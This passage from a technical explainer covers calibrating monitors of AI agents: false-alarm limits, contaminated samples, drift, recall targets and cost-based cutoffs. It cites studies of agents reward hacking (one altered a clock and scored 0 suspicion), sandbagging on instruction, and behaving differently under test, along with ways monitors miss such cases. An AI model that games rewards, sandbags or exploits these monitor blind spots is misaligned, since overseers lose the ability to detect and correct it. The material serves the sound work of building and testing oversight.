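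Both versions need labels. Limiting false alarms requires a sample of sequences known to be safe, drawn from the same source as the traffic the monitor will see. For math problems, the researchers had another model compare final answers with known solutions. For harmful conversations, they used existing ratings of whether an attack had succeeded. A team using presumed-benign traffic assumes the sequences are safe instead of labeling them. The same method can limit misses instead, but it then needs sequences known to be unsafe.

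False alarms stayed within the limits for both versions in the experiments. The researchers compared their monitor with e-valuator, a more complex method that weighs the whole history of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, gives approximate results at a 20% false-alarm limit:

| Test | Recall, single cutoff | Recall, e-valuator | Share of sequence before the alarm, single cutoff | Share of sequence before the alarm, e-valuator |
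|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math errors by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Math errors by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful text (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations (Anthropic Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single cutoff did about as well as the complex method on three of the four tests and usually raised its alarms earlier. But the two rows on harmful content show the main weakness of setting a cutoff from benign traffic. Both monitors met the same false-alarm limit, yet one caught nearly everything and the other about a third. The verifier for FineHarm was trained on examples from that dataset, while the other was a general-purpose safety model. A team could not have determined from the benign scores which of the two it had.

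A 20% limit is also very loose for rare misbehavior. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be real, even with the FineHarm monitor's recall. But tighter limits can sharply reduce recall. Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. One of them ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but at a cutoff meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thirty-eight cases are too few to estimate recall precisely, but the result shows that a monitor can rank attempts well overall and still miss every unsafe one in a test set at a strict cutoff.

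### A fixed false-alarm rate or a fixed number of alerts

Some teams fix the number of alerts instead of the false-alarm rate. They flag the k most suspicious items each day, or cap the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions, as in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026). When misbehavior is rare, the two rules are nearly the same, because almost all the flagged items are benign. They give different results when the amount of misbehavior changes.

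The hypothetical monitor from the first section reads 10,000 actions a day and raises 169 alerts at a cutoff of 80. Suppose the share of positives rises from 1% to 5%, and the new positives get the same range of scores as the old ones.

| Situation | Rule | Alerts | Positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Either | 169 | 70 of 100 |
| Surge | Cutoff stays at 80 | 445 | 350 of 500 |
| Surge | Top 169 only | 169 | About 155 of 500 |
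| No misbehavior | Cutoff stays at 80 | 100 | None to catch |
| No misbehavior | Top 169 only | 169 | None to catch |

With a fixed cutoff, recall stays at 70% during the surge, and the jump in alerts serves as a warning. With a fixed number of alerts, recall drops to about 31% and the daily count looks normal. Nearly every alert is now real, but reviewers would notice this only if somebody kept track of how many alerts were real. On a day with no misbehavior, reviewers get 69 more false alarms with the fixed number than with the fixed cutoff.

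Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alert. If the monitor blocks actions automatically, a fixed cutoff is clearly better in a surge, since it can block 445 actions as easily as 169. If people review the alerts and can read only 200, they will leave 245 unread. If they start with the highest scores, they will find about as many positives as under a budget of 200, but the fixed cutoff also gives them a list of the other suspicious actions and a reason to ask for more reviewers.

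Without such an ordering, a fixed cutoff can work poorly. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes banks whose fixed cutoffs often produced more alerts than they could process, so they dropped alerts about real fraud. The dropped alerts could amount to well over 30% of capacity.

*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, compared two rules that both became stricter as the analysts' queue grew. One alerted on the top share of recent scores, and the other used a cutoff on the estimated probability of fraud. The share-based rule did slightly worse under normal conditions. With half the analysts, its loss share was 40%, against 31% for the probability cutoff, partly because more of its alerts expired unread. The probability of payment fraud is easier to estimate than that of agent misbehavior, but expiring alerts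 would be the same problem for agent monitors.

### When some of the benign traffic is not benign

Everything above assumes that the benign sample contains no positives. Let c be the share of positives in it, R the monitor's recall at the chosen cutoff, and q the share of the whole sample that the cutoff flags. Solving the first section's flag-rate equation for the false-alarm rate F gives

F = (q − c × R) / (1 − c)

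Suppose 6% of the sample is positive, a figure from METR's MALT dataset, and the monitor catches 80% of those positives. If the team chooses a cutoff that flags 5% of the sample, real positives make up 0.06 × 0.80 = 4.8 percentage points of that 5%. Only 0.2 points are false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate is 0.002 / 0.94, or about 0.2%. The team believes the false-alarm rate is 5%, which is more than twenty times the true rate.

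This error makes the monitor miss positives, but it is easy to overlook because it produces fewer false alarms than expected, so nobody complains. The opposite error is small. Even if the monitor caught none of the hidden positives, the true false-alarm rate would be 0.05 / 0.94, or 5.3%.

The effect of contamination depends on how large it is relative to the false-alarm limit. If 1 item in 1,000 is positive and recall is 80%, a cutoff that flags 1% of the sample has a true false-alarm rate of 0.92%, which is close enough. A cutoff that flags 0.1% has a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of what the team intended. But when misbehavior is this rare, a team needs a limit of around 0.1% to get reasonable precision. A team that applies such a limit to unchecked traffic is in effect setting an alert budget, because it controls the share of all items flagged rather than the share of benign items flagged.

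Cleaning the sample by deleting its highest scores also removes the benign items that look most suspicious, and those items determine the false-alarm rate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) compares this method with having people label the 50 highest-scoring items and remove only the confirmed positives. The table gives averages over six image datasets, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

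| Positives in the "benign" sample | False-alarm rate, no cleaning | False-alarm rate, top scores deleted | False-alarm rate, top 50 labeled | Increase in recall from labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

The increases are relative to the recall without cleaning. Labeling 50 items recovered most of what a perfectly clean sample would have given. Checking 50 random items and using only the benign ones as the sample could not work at this limit, because the sample needs at least 99 items.

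A team can also make this mistake without meaning to clean the data. If it takes its benign traffic from sessions that an earlier monitor passed, that monitor has already removed many difficult benign cases, and the new cutoff will probably raise more false alarms than planned.

Fifty labels won't always be enough. In a sample of 10,000 items with the 6% contamination above, 480 positives score above the cutoff, and removing 50 of them would change little. Reading those 50 would still be worthwhile because nearly all would be real positives, and the team would learn that its assumption was badly wrong.

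A team can also correct for contamination by calculation. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, estimate how far the true false-alarm rate falls below the apparent one and lower the cutoff accordingly. If the team also has a sample of pure positives, their correction becomes

q − F = c / (1 − c) × (R − q)

In the example, 0.06 / 0.94 × (0.80 − 0.05) is 4.8 percentage points, as before. Yao and colleagues stress that the team should use a deliberately low estimate of the contamination. An estimate that is right on average will sometimes be too high, and the correction will then push the false-alarm rate over the limit. The larger difficulty is that the formula includes recall, so a team needs a sample of positives to use it, and the main attraction of this approach was not needing one.

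### Correlated items and changing traffic

The minimum of 299 refers to independent items, but a monitor's errors within one session tend to cluster, as noted earlier. Survey statisticians use a rough formula for the number of independent items that a clustered sample is worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of items per cluster and r is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With 3,000 actions from 30 sessions of 100 actions each, a correlation of just 0.1 gives an effective size of 275. The sample looks ten times larger than necessary but falls short of 299.

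The safest remedy is to treat each session as one case, or each user if one person's sessions resemble each other, and to give each case its highest score. Even a large dataset can then contain few cases. In one of Gao's tests, the data contained only 23 independent benign cases, while a 10% limit with 95% confidence needs 29. Gao's procedure set no cutoff, which is better than reporting zero false alarms from a monitor that never raises an alarm. To get error bars on a cutoff already in use, a team can resample whole blocks of data, as *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) does with calendar days.

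Traffic also changes as users find new tasks, a company adds tools, and developers replace the agent or the monitor, which a later section covers. In another of Gao's tests, cutoffs meant for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. *ConfGuard* (2026) found a milder effect in a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, where the limit on wrong escalations was 5%. When the calibration data matched the conditions of use, the monitor wrongly escalated 2.1% to 3.4% of cases on average. When the researchers calibrated it on smoothly changing equipment and used it on equipment that switched between modes, the average rose to 4.0%, and one run reached 6.1%.

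The usual response is to reset the cutoff using recent traffic. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies tool calls by language models, suggests measuring how far the new traffic has moved from the old and recalibrating once the old cutoff is close to exceeding its limit. This avoids constant recalibration. But if the recent traffic includes a wave of misuse, recalibrating on it means counting that misuse as normal.

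A cutoff that adjusts itself continuously has this problem in a purer form. In the version that Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyzes, the cutoff changes after every item:

new cutoff = old cutoff + η × (alert − α)

Here "alert" is 1 if the monitor flagged the item and 0 if it didn't, α is the target alert rate, and η sets how fast the cutoff moves. Each alert raises the cutoff much more than each unflagged item lowers it, so the long-run alert rate settles at α as long as the cutoff stays bounded.

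Atarmla proved that a lasting rise of size d in the scores produces only about d / η extra alerts in total, no matter how long it lasts. With η = 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, a permanent 10-point rise causes about 20 extra alerts, after which the alert rate returns to normal. A gradual rise is even harder to notice. If scores climb by one point every 2,000 items, the alert rate goes from 1% to just 1.1% and stays there. These results apply when all scores shift, not when there are a few bad sessions among many good ones. Still, a self-adjusting cutoff amounts to a fixed alert budget in the long run, so it also loses recall in a lasting surge.

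A team can instead leave the cutoff fixed and watch for a change in the flag rate. If it runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a test that keeps the total risk of a false alarm within a limit, however often the team checks. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares current event rates with those from an initial period without drift and adds up the evidence for an increase. Because the baseline comes from that initial period, later gradual changes don't alter it.

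No such test can distinguish harmless drift from a surge in misbehavior, because both can raise the flag rate by the same amount. Suppose the rate doubles from 1% to 2% on 100,000 items a day, adding 1,000 alerts. Before changing the cutoff, someone could read a random sample of 50 of that day's alerts. If 25 of them are real, raising the cutoff to bring the rate back to 1% would hide part of an attack. If all 50 are false, the ordinary traffic has probably changed, and the team can use it to set a new cutoff.

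## Setting the cutoff from recorded and constructed misbehavior

A program that flagged 1% of items at random would meet a 1% limit on false alarms but catch only 1% of the misbehavior. On benign traffic alone, nobody could tell it apart from an excellent monitor. Real monitors can fail in a similar way; one of Gao's caught none of 38 unsafe cases.

A few positives are enough to expose the worst failures. A monitor with 80% recall has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing all five of five independent positives, while the random program would miss all five 95% of the time. This is a good reason to collect or construct some misbehavior before relying on a monitor, and to require a minimum recall on it.

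The score of a missed case also shows whether a different cutoff would help. METR describes an agent that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead altered the clock, so that the scoring program measured a thousandth of the real time. A monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0. No cutoff could catch it without flagging every transcript, so only a better monitor would have helped.

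### Choosing a cutoff for a recall target

The team first decides whether a failed attempt counts as a positive. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a study of monitors for reward hacking, counts every attempt because monitors are meant to flag attempts. It reports results for successful hacks separately. METR also counted attempts, partly because it is often unclear what success would mean.

Next, the team gathers recorded incidents from user complaints, investigations and old alerts. It then adds constructed cases, for example by instructing an agent to misbehave. It should note where each case came from, because combined recall can meet the target even when the monitor does poorly on one source. Suppose a monitor catches 171 of 180 constructed cases but only 10 of 20 recorded ones. Its combined recall is 90.5%, which meets a 90% target, although it misses half of the recorded incidents.

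The team then sets some cases aside and uses the rest to improve the monitor's prompt. It should divide them by incident or source, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) show how much the split matters. They trained a small model to detect reward hacking in examples from six public datasets. On new examples from the same datasets, it ranked hacks above honest work 99.7% of the time. When they trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, the figure averaged 89.5%. A prompted monitor isn't trained this way, but rewriting its prompt after every miss can similarly fit it to the known cases.

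Once the prompt is final, the team scores the held-out positives and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If it uses the (k + 1)-th lowest score as the cutoff and flags everything at or above it, at most k of the held-out positives are missed. With m independent positives and a recall target R,

probability that true recall is below R ≤ Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × (1 − R)^j × R^(m − j)

This is the Neyman-Pearson rule from the previous section, with misses in place of false alarms. The team picks the largest k that keeps the sum within the risk it accepts. If the team allows no misses, the sum is R^m, so 95% confidence requires 14 positives for a recall of 80%, 29 for 90% and 59 for 95%.

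The table shows how many misses a 90% target allows, with 95% confidence.

| Held-out positives | Misses allowed | Recall required on the held-out positives |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 100% |
| 52 | 1 | 98% |
| 103 | 5 | 95% |
| 300 | 21 | 93% |

Auto mode's complete check, which missed about nine of Anthropic's 52 recorded dangerous actions, would fall far short of this target. With only 29 positives, the lowest-scoring one sets the cutoff. If its score is 0, as in the clock example, the monitor has to flag everything.

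Last, the team runs the monitor on benign traffic to see how many false alarms the cutoff produces. If there are more false alarms than reviewers can handle, the team can accept lower recall, add a second stage or improve the monitor. But if the team revises the prompt after seeing which held-out cases the monitor missed, it needs new held-out cases for the next test.

### What METR collected and measured

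The best-documented collection of this kind is MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which METR published in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working as agents on 403 software and research tasks.

| Kind of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Unprompted reward hacking | 103 |
| Unprompted giving up with ample resources left | 32 |
| Unprompted reasoning about aspects of the task | 15 |
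| Other unprompted behavior, such as hardcoding answers | 34 |
| Prompted misbehavior, mostly forms of sandbagging | 1,505 |
| Benign, confirmed by reviewers | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 |

Some transcripts have several labels, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total.

METR found the natural reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit," and having models classify transcripts. People then reviewed every case. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found only the few runs where agents gave up early, which may have innocent explanations.

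METR therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse certain topics or imitate a weaker model, without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the transcripts easy to identify. METR had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, edit the reasoning, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task." It put the benign transcripts through the same procedure so that traces of editing wouldn't distinguish the two groups, and it found no incorrect edits in a hundred transcripts it checked.

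METR estimates that 6% of the presumed-benign transcripts are mislabeled, and it tested its monitors only on reviewed transcripts. Each monitor read a transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR chose a 5% false-alarm rate because that was about what its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR rounds these figures to 80–90% in its summary.

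With just 103 natural cases of reward hacking, the 87% recall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 92%. A team that required 90% recall would have needed a looser cutoff, but the scores left little room to adjust it. Most of the monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, although the best one, GPT-5, did so more often.

METR warns that its prompted cases are often obvious and that real agents might be subtler, so good results on MALT may overstate how well a monitor works. Sophisticated sandbagging could look like the work of a weaker model. METR found that hiding the agents' reasoning from the monitors noticeably lowered recall on sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. Some of the sandbagging was therefore easy to catch only because the agent had written down its intention. METR concludes that strong performance on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary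 for detecting real-world risks.

These numbers also come from monitors that are more than a year old. The best 2026 models in Hall and Thompson's retest, described earlier, did much better on reward hacking but about the same on sandbagging. But using newer monitors doesn't make the prompted cases more realistic.

Quan and colleagues instead used MALT in a comparison across datasets. They gave six inexpensive models the same prompt and the same cutoff, 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. For the four strongest models with complete results, recall was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, another collection of long coding sessions with tools, than on the other four datasets. A team that set its cutoff using those four datasets would have badly overestimated its recall on agent transcripts.

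TRACE consists of prompted misbehavior in simulated environments, so the difference isn't simply one between real and constructed cases. Quan and colleagues note that length, task type, labeling and tool use all vary together. But most agent monitors have to read long sessions with tool use, so short constructed examples are a poor basis for setting their cutoffs.

### Working with one to ten positives

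Many teams will have far fewer than 103 natural cases. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studies how to use so few. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and unlike a prompted monitor it has to learn from labeled examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognize spam emails and dishonest answers, using either many benign examples (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) or only as many benign examples as positive ones.

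The table shows how much the extra benign examples raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over the five best probes.

| Positives used in training | Gain in recall, spam | Gain in recall, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 50 to 150 | 1.5 points | 4.1 points |

For spam, the extra benign examples helped mostly when positives were scarce. For dishonesty, they raised recall by about the same amount whether or not positives were scarce, although the gain in overall ranking shrank when there were more positives. The benefit was somewhat specific to the training data. When the researchers took probes trained on emails with 1 to 10 positives and tested them on spam text messages, the extra benign emails lowered recall by 3.1 points.

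Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam based on the 1 to 10 real examples. Doubling the positives with these emails raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially with very few real examples. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the model-written emails, some of which were very similar to one another.

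The lesson about benign examples doesn't carry over directly to a prompted monitor, which gets its definition of the harm from its prompt. Thousands of benign examples won't improve its judgment unless someone uses them to revise the prompt, but they are still useful for measuring false alarms.

The lesson about model-written cases applies here too, because variations on one incident are not independent tests. Suppose a team turns 3 real incidents into 60 cases, 20 for each. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the formula for clustered samples in the previous section gives an effective size of 60 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 6. That is too few to certify 95% recall, although 60 independent cases could be enough.

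A team with a handful of positives also couldn't repeat this study's measurements. Tyagi and Heimersheim held back no positives for choosing settings, since a team with so few couldn't spare them, but they measured recall on a separate test set that was half positive. They also used the results to pick the five best probes. With three real positives, a team might have a good probe or prompt and no way to confirm it.

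### Why recall on collected positives can mislead

The sample-size rule above guarantees recall only for positives like the ones in the sample. Collected positives differ from the rest because somebody found them. If an earlier monitor found them, they are the cases that are easy for monitors to detect. In the extreme case, a team that tests a monitor on positives from its own alerts will measure 100% recall, whatever the true figure is.

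Let s be the share of all positives that the team has found. Then

true recall = s × (recall on found positives) + (1 − s) × (recall on the others)

Suppose there were 100 cases of misbehavior last month and the old monitor found 60. The new monitor catches 57 of those 60, and the team reports 95% recall. If the new monitor catches only 10 of the 40 cases the old one missed, its true recall is 67%. Collecting more positives with the old monitor would make the 95% more precise without bringing it any closer to 67%.

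In MALT, the 
share of misbehavior that the searches missed could be large. Six percent of its 8,229 presumed-benign transcripts is about 490. If all of those are natural misbehavior that METR overlooked, its searches found at most 184 of about 680 natural cases, or 27%. With s at 27%, a monitor that catches 87% of the found cases could have a true recall anywhere from 24% to 96%. This range is only illustrative, because the 87% refers to reward hacking and many of the overlooked cases may be milder. But the search methods give some reason to expect lower recall on the overlooked cases, since an agent that writes "exploit" in its reasoning is easier for both a keyword search and a monitor to catch.

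Finding incidents in several unrelated ways reduces this bias. METR used other methods to find a few obvious reward hacks that its monitors had missed, and a test set made from the monitors' alerts would have left them out.

Constructed cases avoid this selection but may not resemble real misbehavior. They can be too easy, as when an agent announces its sabotage, or too hard, if they were written to evade the monitor. When they are too hard, meeting a recall target requires a looser cutoff than real misbehavior would, which causes more false alarms. A later section gives the gap that Anthropic measured between recorded and synthetic cases for auto mode.

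Agents also behave differently in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

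Tests may therefore produce plenty of misbehavior that differs from what a monitor would encounter in real projects. If an agent ignores a warning because it thinks the test is about speed, and says so in its reasoning, a monitor may detect that more easily than the same mistake in a real project. This effect is plausible, but Hsu and Arnesen did not measure it because they studied the agents and not the monitors.

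### Making test cases more like real ones

The most direct remedy is to replay recorded incidents through the monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents alongside simulated attacks, and a later section covers the results. Real incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to construct. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees using a model trained for long tasks ran into new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Replayed incidents are realistic, but they are still a selected sample, because a team can replay only the incidents it has found.

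Another method is to edit a real transcript, for example by replacing one harmless command with a dangerous one. Everything else stays realistic, and the original serves as a matched benign case. If the monitor flags both versions, the alert isn't evidence that it detected the dangerous command. However, the rest of the session doesn't reflect the change. An agent that has just deleted a database would not normally keep querying it, and a monitor could detect the inconsistency. Smaller edits carry less of this risk. METR had a model rewrite agents' reasoning in four harder-to-follow styles, such as vague or multilingual text, and the monitors did about as well as before.

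A third option is to put an agent in a real context and let it misbehave on its own. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last response from recent conversations and has a new model write another. Nobody writes prompts for the test or chooses them for their difficulty. The company analyzed about 1.3 million conversations this way and compared its predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behavior with what happened after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around tenfold.

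The models also rarely classified the simulated conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of simulated traffic, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests, such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) makes a similar division. It discusses external validity (whether test results carry over to real use) under fixed tests for known risks, and groups deployment simulation with the methods for understanding models during training and use.

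Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 transcripts from its employees' coding agents. At first, the simulated sessions were easy to tell from real ones. After OpenAI also gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past responses, another model asked to tell them apart did little better than chance.

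A team that needs positives is limited mainly by how rare they are. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 10,000 responses, the team needs about 290,000 responses to get the 29 positives for a 90% recall target. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and the company still uses adversarial tests for rare, severe harms.

Someone also has to find the misbehavior among all those responses. OpenAI uses automated graders for this and notes that detecting some behaviors depends on the model's written reasoning. If the graders miss subtle cases, the new test set will lack them, even if the conversations are realistic. To estimate how many cases the graders miss, someone has to check a random sample of the responses they passed, as a later section explains.

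## Setting the cutoff from the costs of errors

Teams often choose a limit on false alarms, such as 1%, or a recall target, such as 90%, simply because it is a round number. A team that knows how bad each kind of error is needs neither. It can set the cutoff at the score above which raising an alert is expected to do less harm than not raising one. This requires the monitor's scores to be accurate probabilities.

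### Deriving the cutoff

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard rule. Let p be the probability that an item is positive, given everything the monitor has read. An alert is a mistake if the item is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. Silence is a mistake if the item is positive, so its expected cost is p × cost of a miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

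p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a review costs $20 and a miss costs $20,000, the cutoff is 20 / 20,020, or about 0.1%. An item that is 99.8% likely to be harmless is therefore worth reviewing, because its 0.2% chance of being harmful is above the cutoff. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

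Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they need not be in money, but both must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticizes a widely used dataset on bank loans whose cost table assigns the bank a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although no money moves in either case. A monitoring team can make a similar mistake by leaving out the $20 spent reviewing each real case, or by assuming that reviewers recognize every real case they read. If reviewers miss 30% of them, an alert on a real case saves $14,000 on average instead of $20,000, and the cutoff rises to 0.14%.

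When costs differ between items, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) recommends a separate cutoff for each one. The cutoff is 9% if an agent is about to delete a scratch folder worth $200, but 0.01% if it is about to delete a database worth $200,000. A single limit on false alarms can't account for this difference in cost.

In the first section, the best operating point was where a straight line touched the ROC curve. With calibrated scores, the cost rule gives the same point without the curve, and so without the labels needed to draw it. A team can also use the rule to question its alert budget. If more items exceed the cutoff than reviewers can read, the expected loss from each unread alert is greater than the cost of reading it, which is an argument for hiring more reviewers.

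### Correcting the score for the base rate

A score can be perfectly calibrated on a test set and badly wrong in use, because the test set contains far more positives. Elkan proved a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. It is simplest with odds. If b is the base rate in the test set and b′ is the base rate in use, then

odds in use = odds on the test set × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

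Suppose a monitor calibrated on a half-positive test set gives an item a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If 1 in 1,000 items is positive in deployment, the odds become 9 × 1/999, so the item has only a 0.9% chance of being positive.

| Score on a half-positive test set | Probability at 1 in 100 | Probability at 1 in 1,000 | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
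| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

A team that skipped the correction and applied the 0.1% cutoff directly to these scores would review items with a real probability of about one in a million, spending $20 on each review to avoid an expected loss of two cents.

With the correction, the 0.1% cutoff corresponds to a score of 0.09 if the base rate is 1 in 100, 0.5 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 0.91 if it is 1 in 10,000. A team that is unsure of the base rate within this range has little basis for choosing a score cutoff, and the flag rate is a poor guide to the base rate when misbehavior is rare. The formula also assumes that only the proportion of positives differs between the test set and actual use, so that positives look the same in both. The previous section gave several reasons to doubt this for constructed cases.

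Nobody knows what base rate a prompted monitor's scores reflect, either. Stating the base rate in the prompt helps somewhat. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four models estimate the chance that a code patch would fail. When they lowered the failure rate stated in the prompt from 50% to 10%, the models' average estimates fell by 9 to 24 percentage points. Elkan's formula would lower a 50% estimate by 40 points and an 80% estimate by 49, so the models probably adjusted too little, although estimates that were already low had less room to fall.

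### Calibration near zero

A team can get a probability from a prompted monitor by asking for one, by reading the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next token, or by running the monitor several times and taking the fraction of "yes" answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly calibrated on another.

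Stated probabilities are too coarse for a cutoff of 0.1%. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models' stated confidence is mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of 5. A monitor that answers "no" with 95% confidence is giving a 5% probability of harm, which is fifty times the cutoff. If the monitor only uses multiples of 5, every item will be sent for review except those it answers "no" with 100% confidence.

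*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) measured this coarseness on 25 combinations of models and question sets. Confidence in the answer, once converted to a probability, usually ranked cases well, but it had a median of only six distinct levels, and 58% of cases typically shared one level. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six tests, and in one of them the ranking became about as bad as random.

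Token probabilities are finer-grained but often more overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six small or mid-sized open models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability | Token probability, harmful items | Token probability, benign items |
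|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9 | 13 | 8 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 17 | 7 | 26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4 | 13 | 31 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 37 | 3 | 73 |

Since real traffic is nearly all benign, the last column is the best guide to the gap a team would see in use. Llama does far worse there than overall because it flagged 85% of benign items. OLMo looks excellent there, even though it missed 54% of harmful items. When harms are rare, a monitor can easily be well calibrated without detecting any of them. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a monitor that gave every item a score of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell harmful items from benign ones.

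Hu reduced the gap for token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted on labeled data. The constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so a raw token probability of 0.1% became anything from 7% to 32%. These probabilities assume a mix that is half harmful, so a team would still have to apply Elkan's correction. Rescaling also keeps the scores in the same order. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which studies predictions of rare violence, proves that this kind of recalibration doesn't change how well a tool separates positives from negatives.

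Hu's models are old, but strong newer classifiers can have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate dedicated safety models in its tests, made errors with over 90% confidence considerably more often than a better-calibrated model. For general-purpose models that judge other models' answers, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, and that flagship models released since 2025 could state their confidence without losing accuracy.

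Repeated votes also give only coarse probabilities. *PreAct-Bench* used the share of runs that predicted misbehavior as its probability. With ten runs, the smallest share above zero is 10%, so a cutoff of 0.1% means alerting on a single vote. More runs may not help, because a model that misreads an item the same way every time will still vote unanimously for the wrong answer. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that calibration was best at about ten runs for most models and that models tended to become overconfident with more.

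There is little direct evidence on probabilities near zero, and it is mixed. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model estimated which answer was better in each of 490 pairs. When its token probabilities gave the first answer an average chance of 3%, that answer won 31% of the time. Its stated probabilities were much more accurate. In their lowest group, they gave the first answer an average chance of 17%, and it won 12% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were fairly well calibrated on events to which they gave less than a 10% chance. But a group that runs from 0% to 10% can't show whether a score of 0.1% means a real probability of 0.1% or 1%. If a miss costs $20,000, the expected loss is $20 in the first case, which barely justifies a $20 review, and $200 in the second.

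Checking calibration at 0.1% directly would take a very large number of labels. If reviewers labeled 10,000 items that all deserve a score of 0.1%, they would find about ten positives. Even if they found exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.05% to 0.18%. So the cost rule removes the need for an error-rate target, but it still requires labels for calibration.

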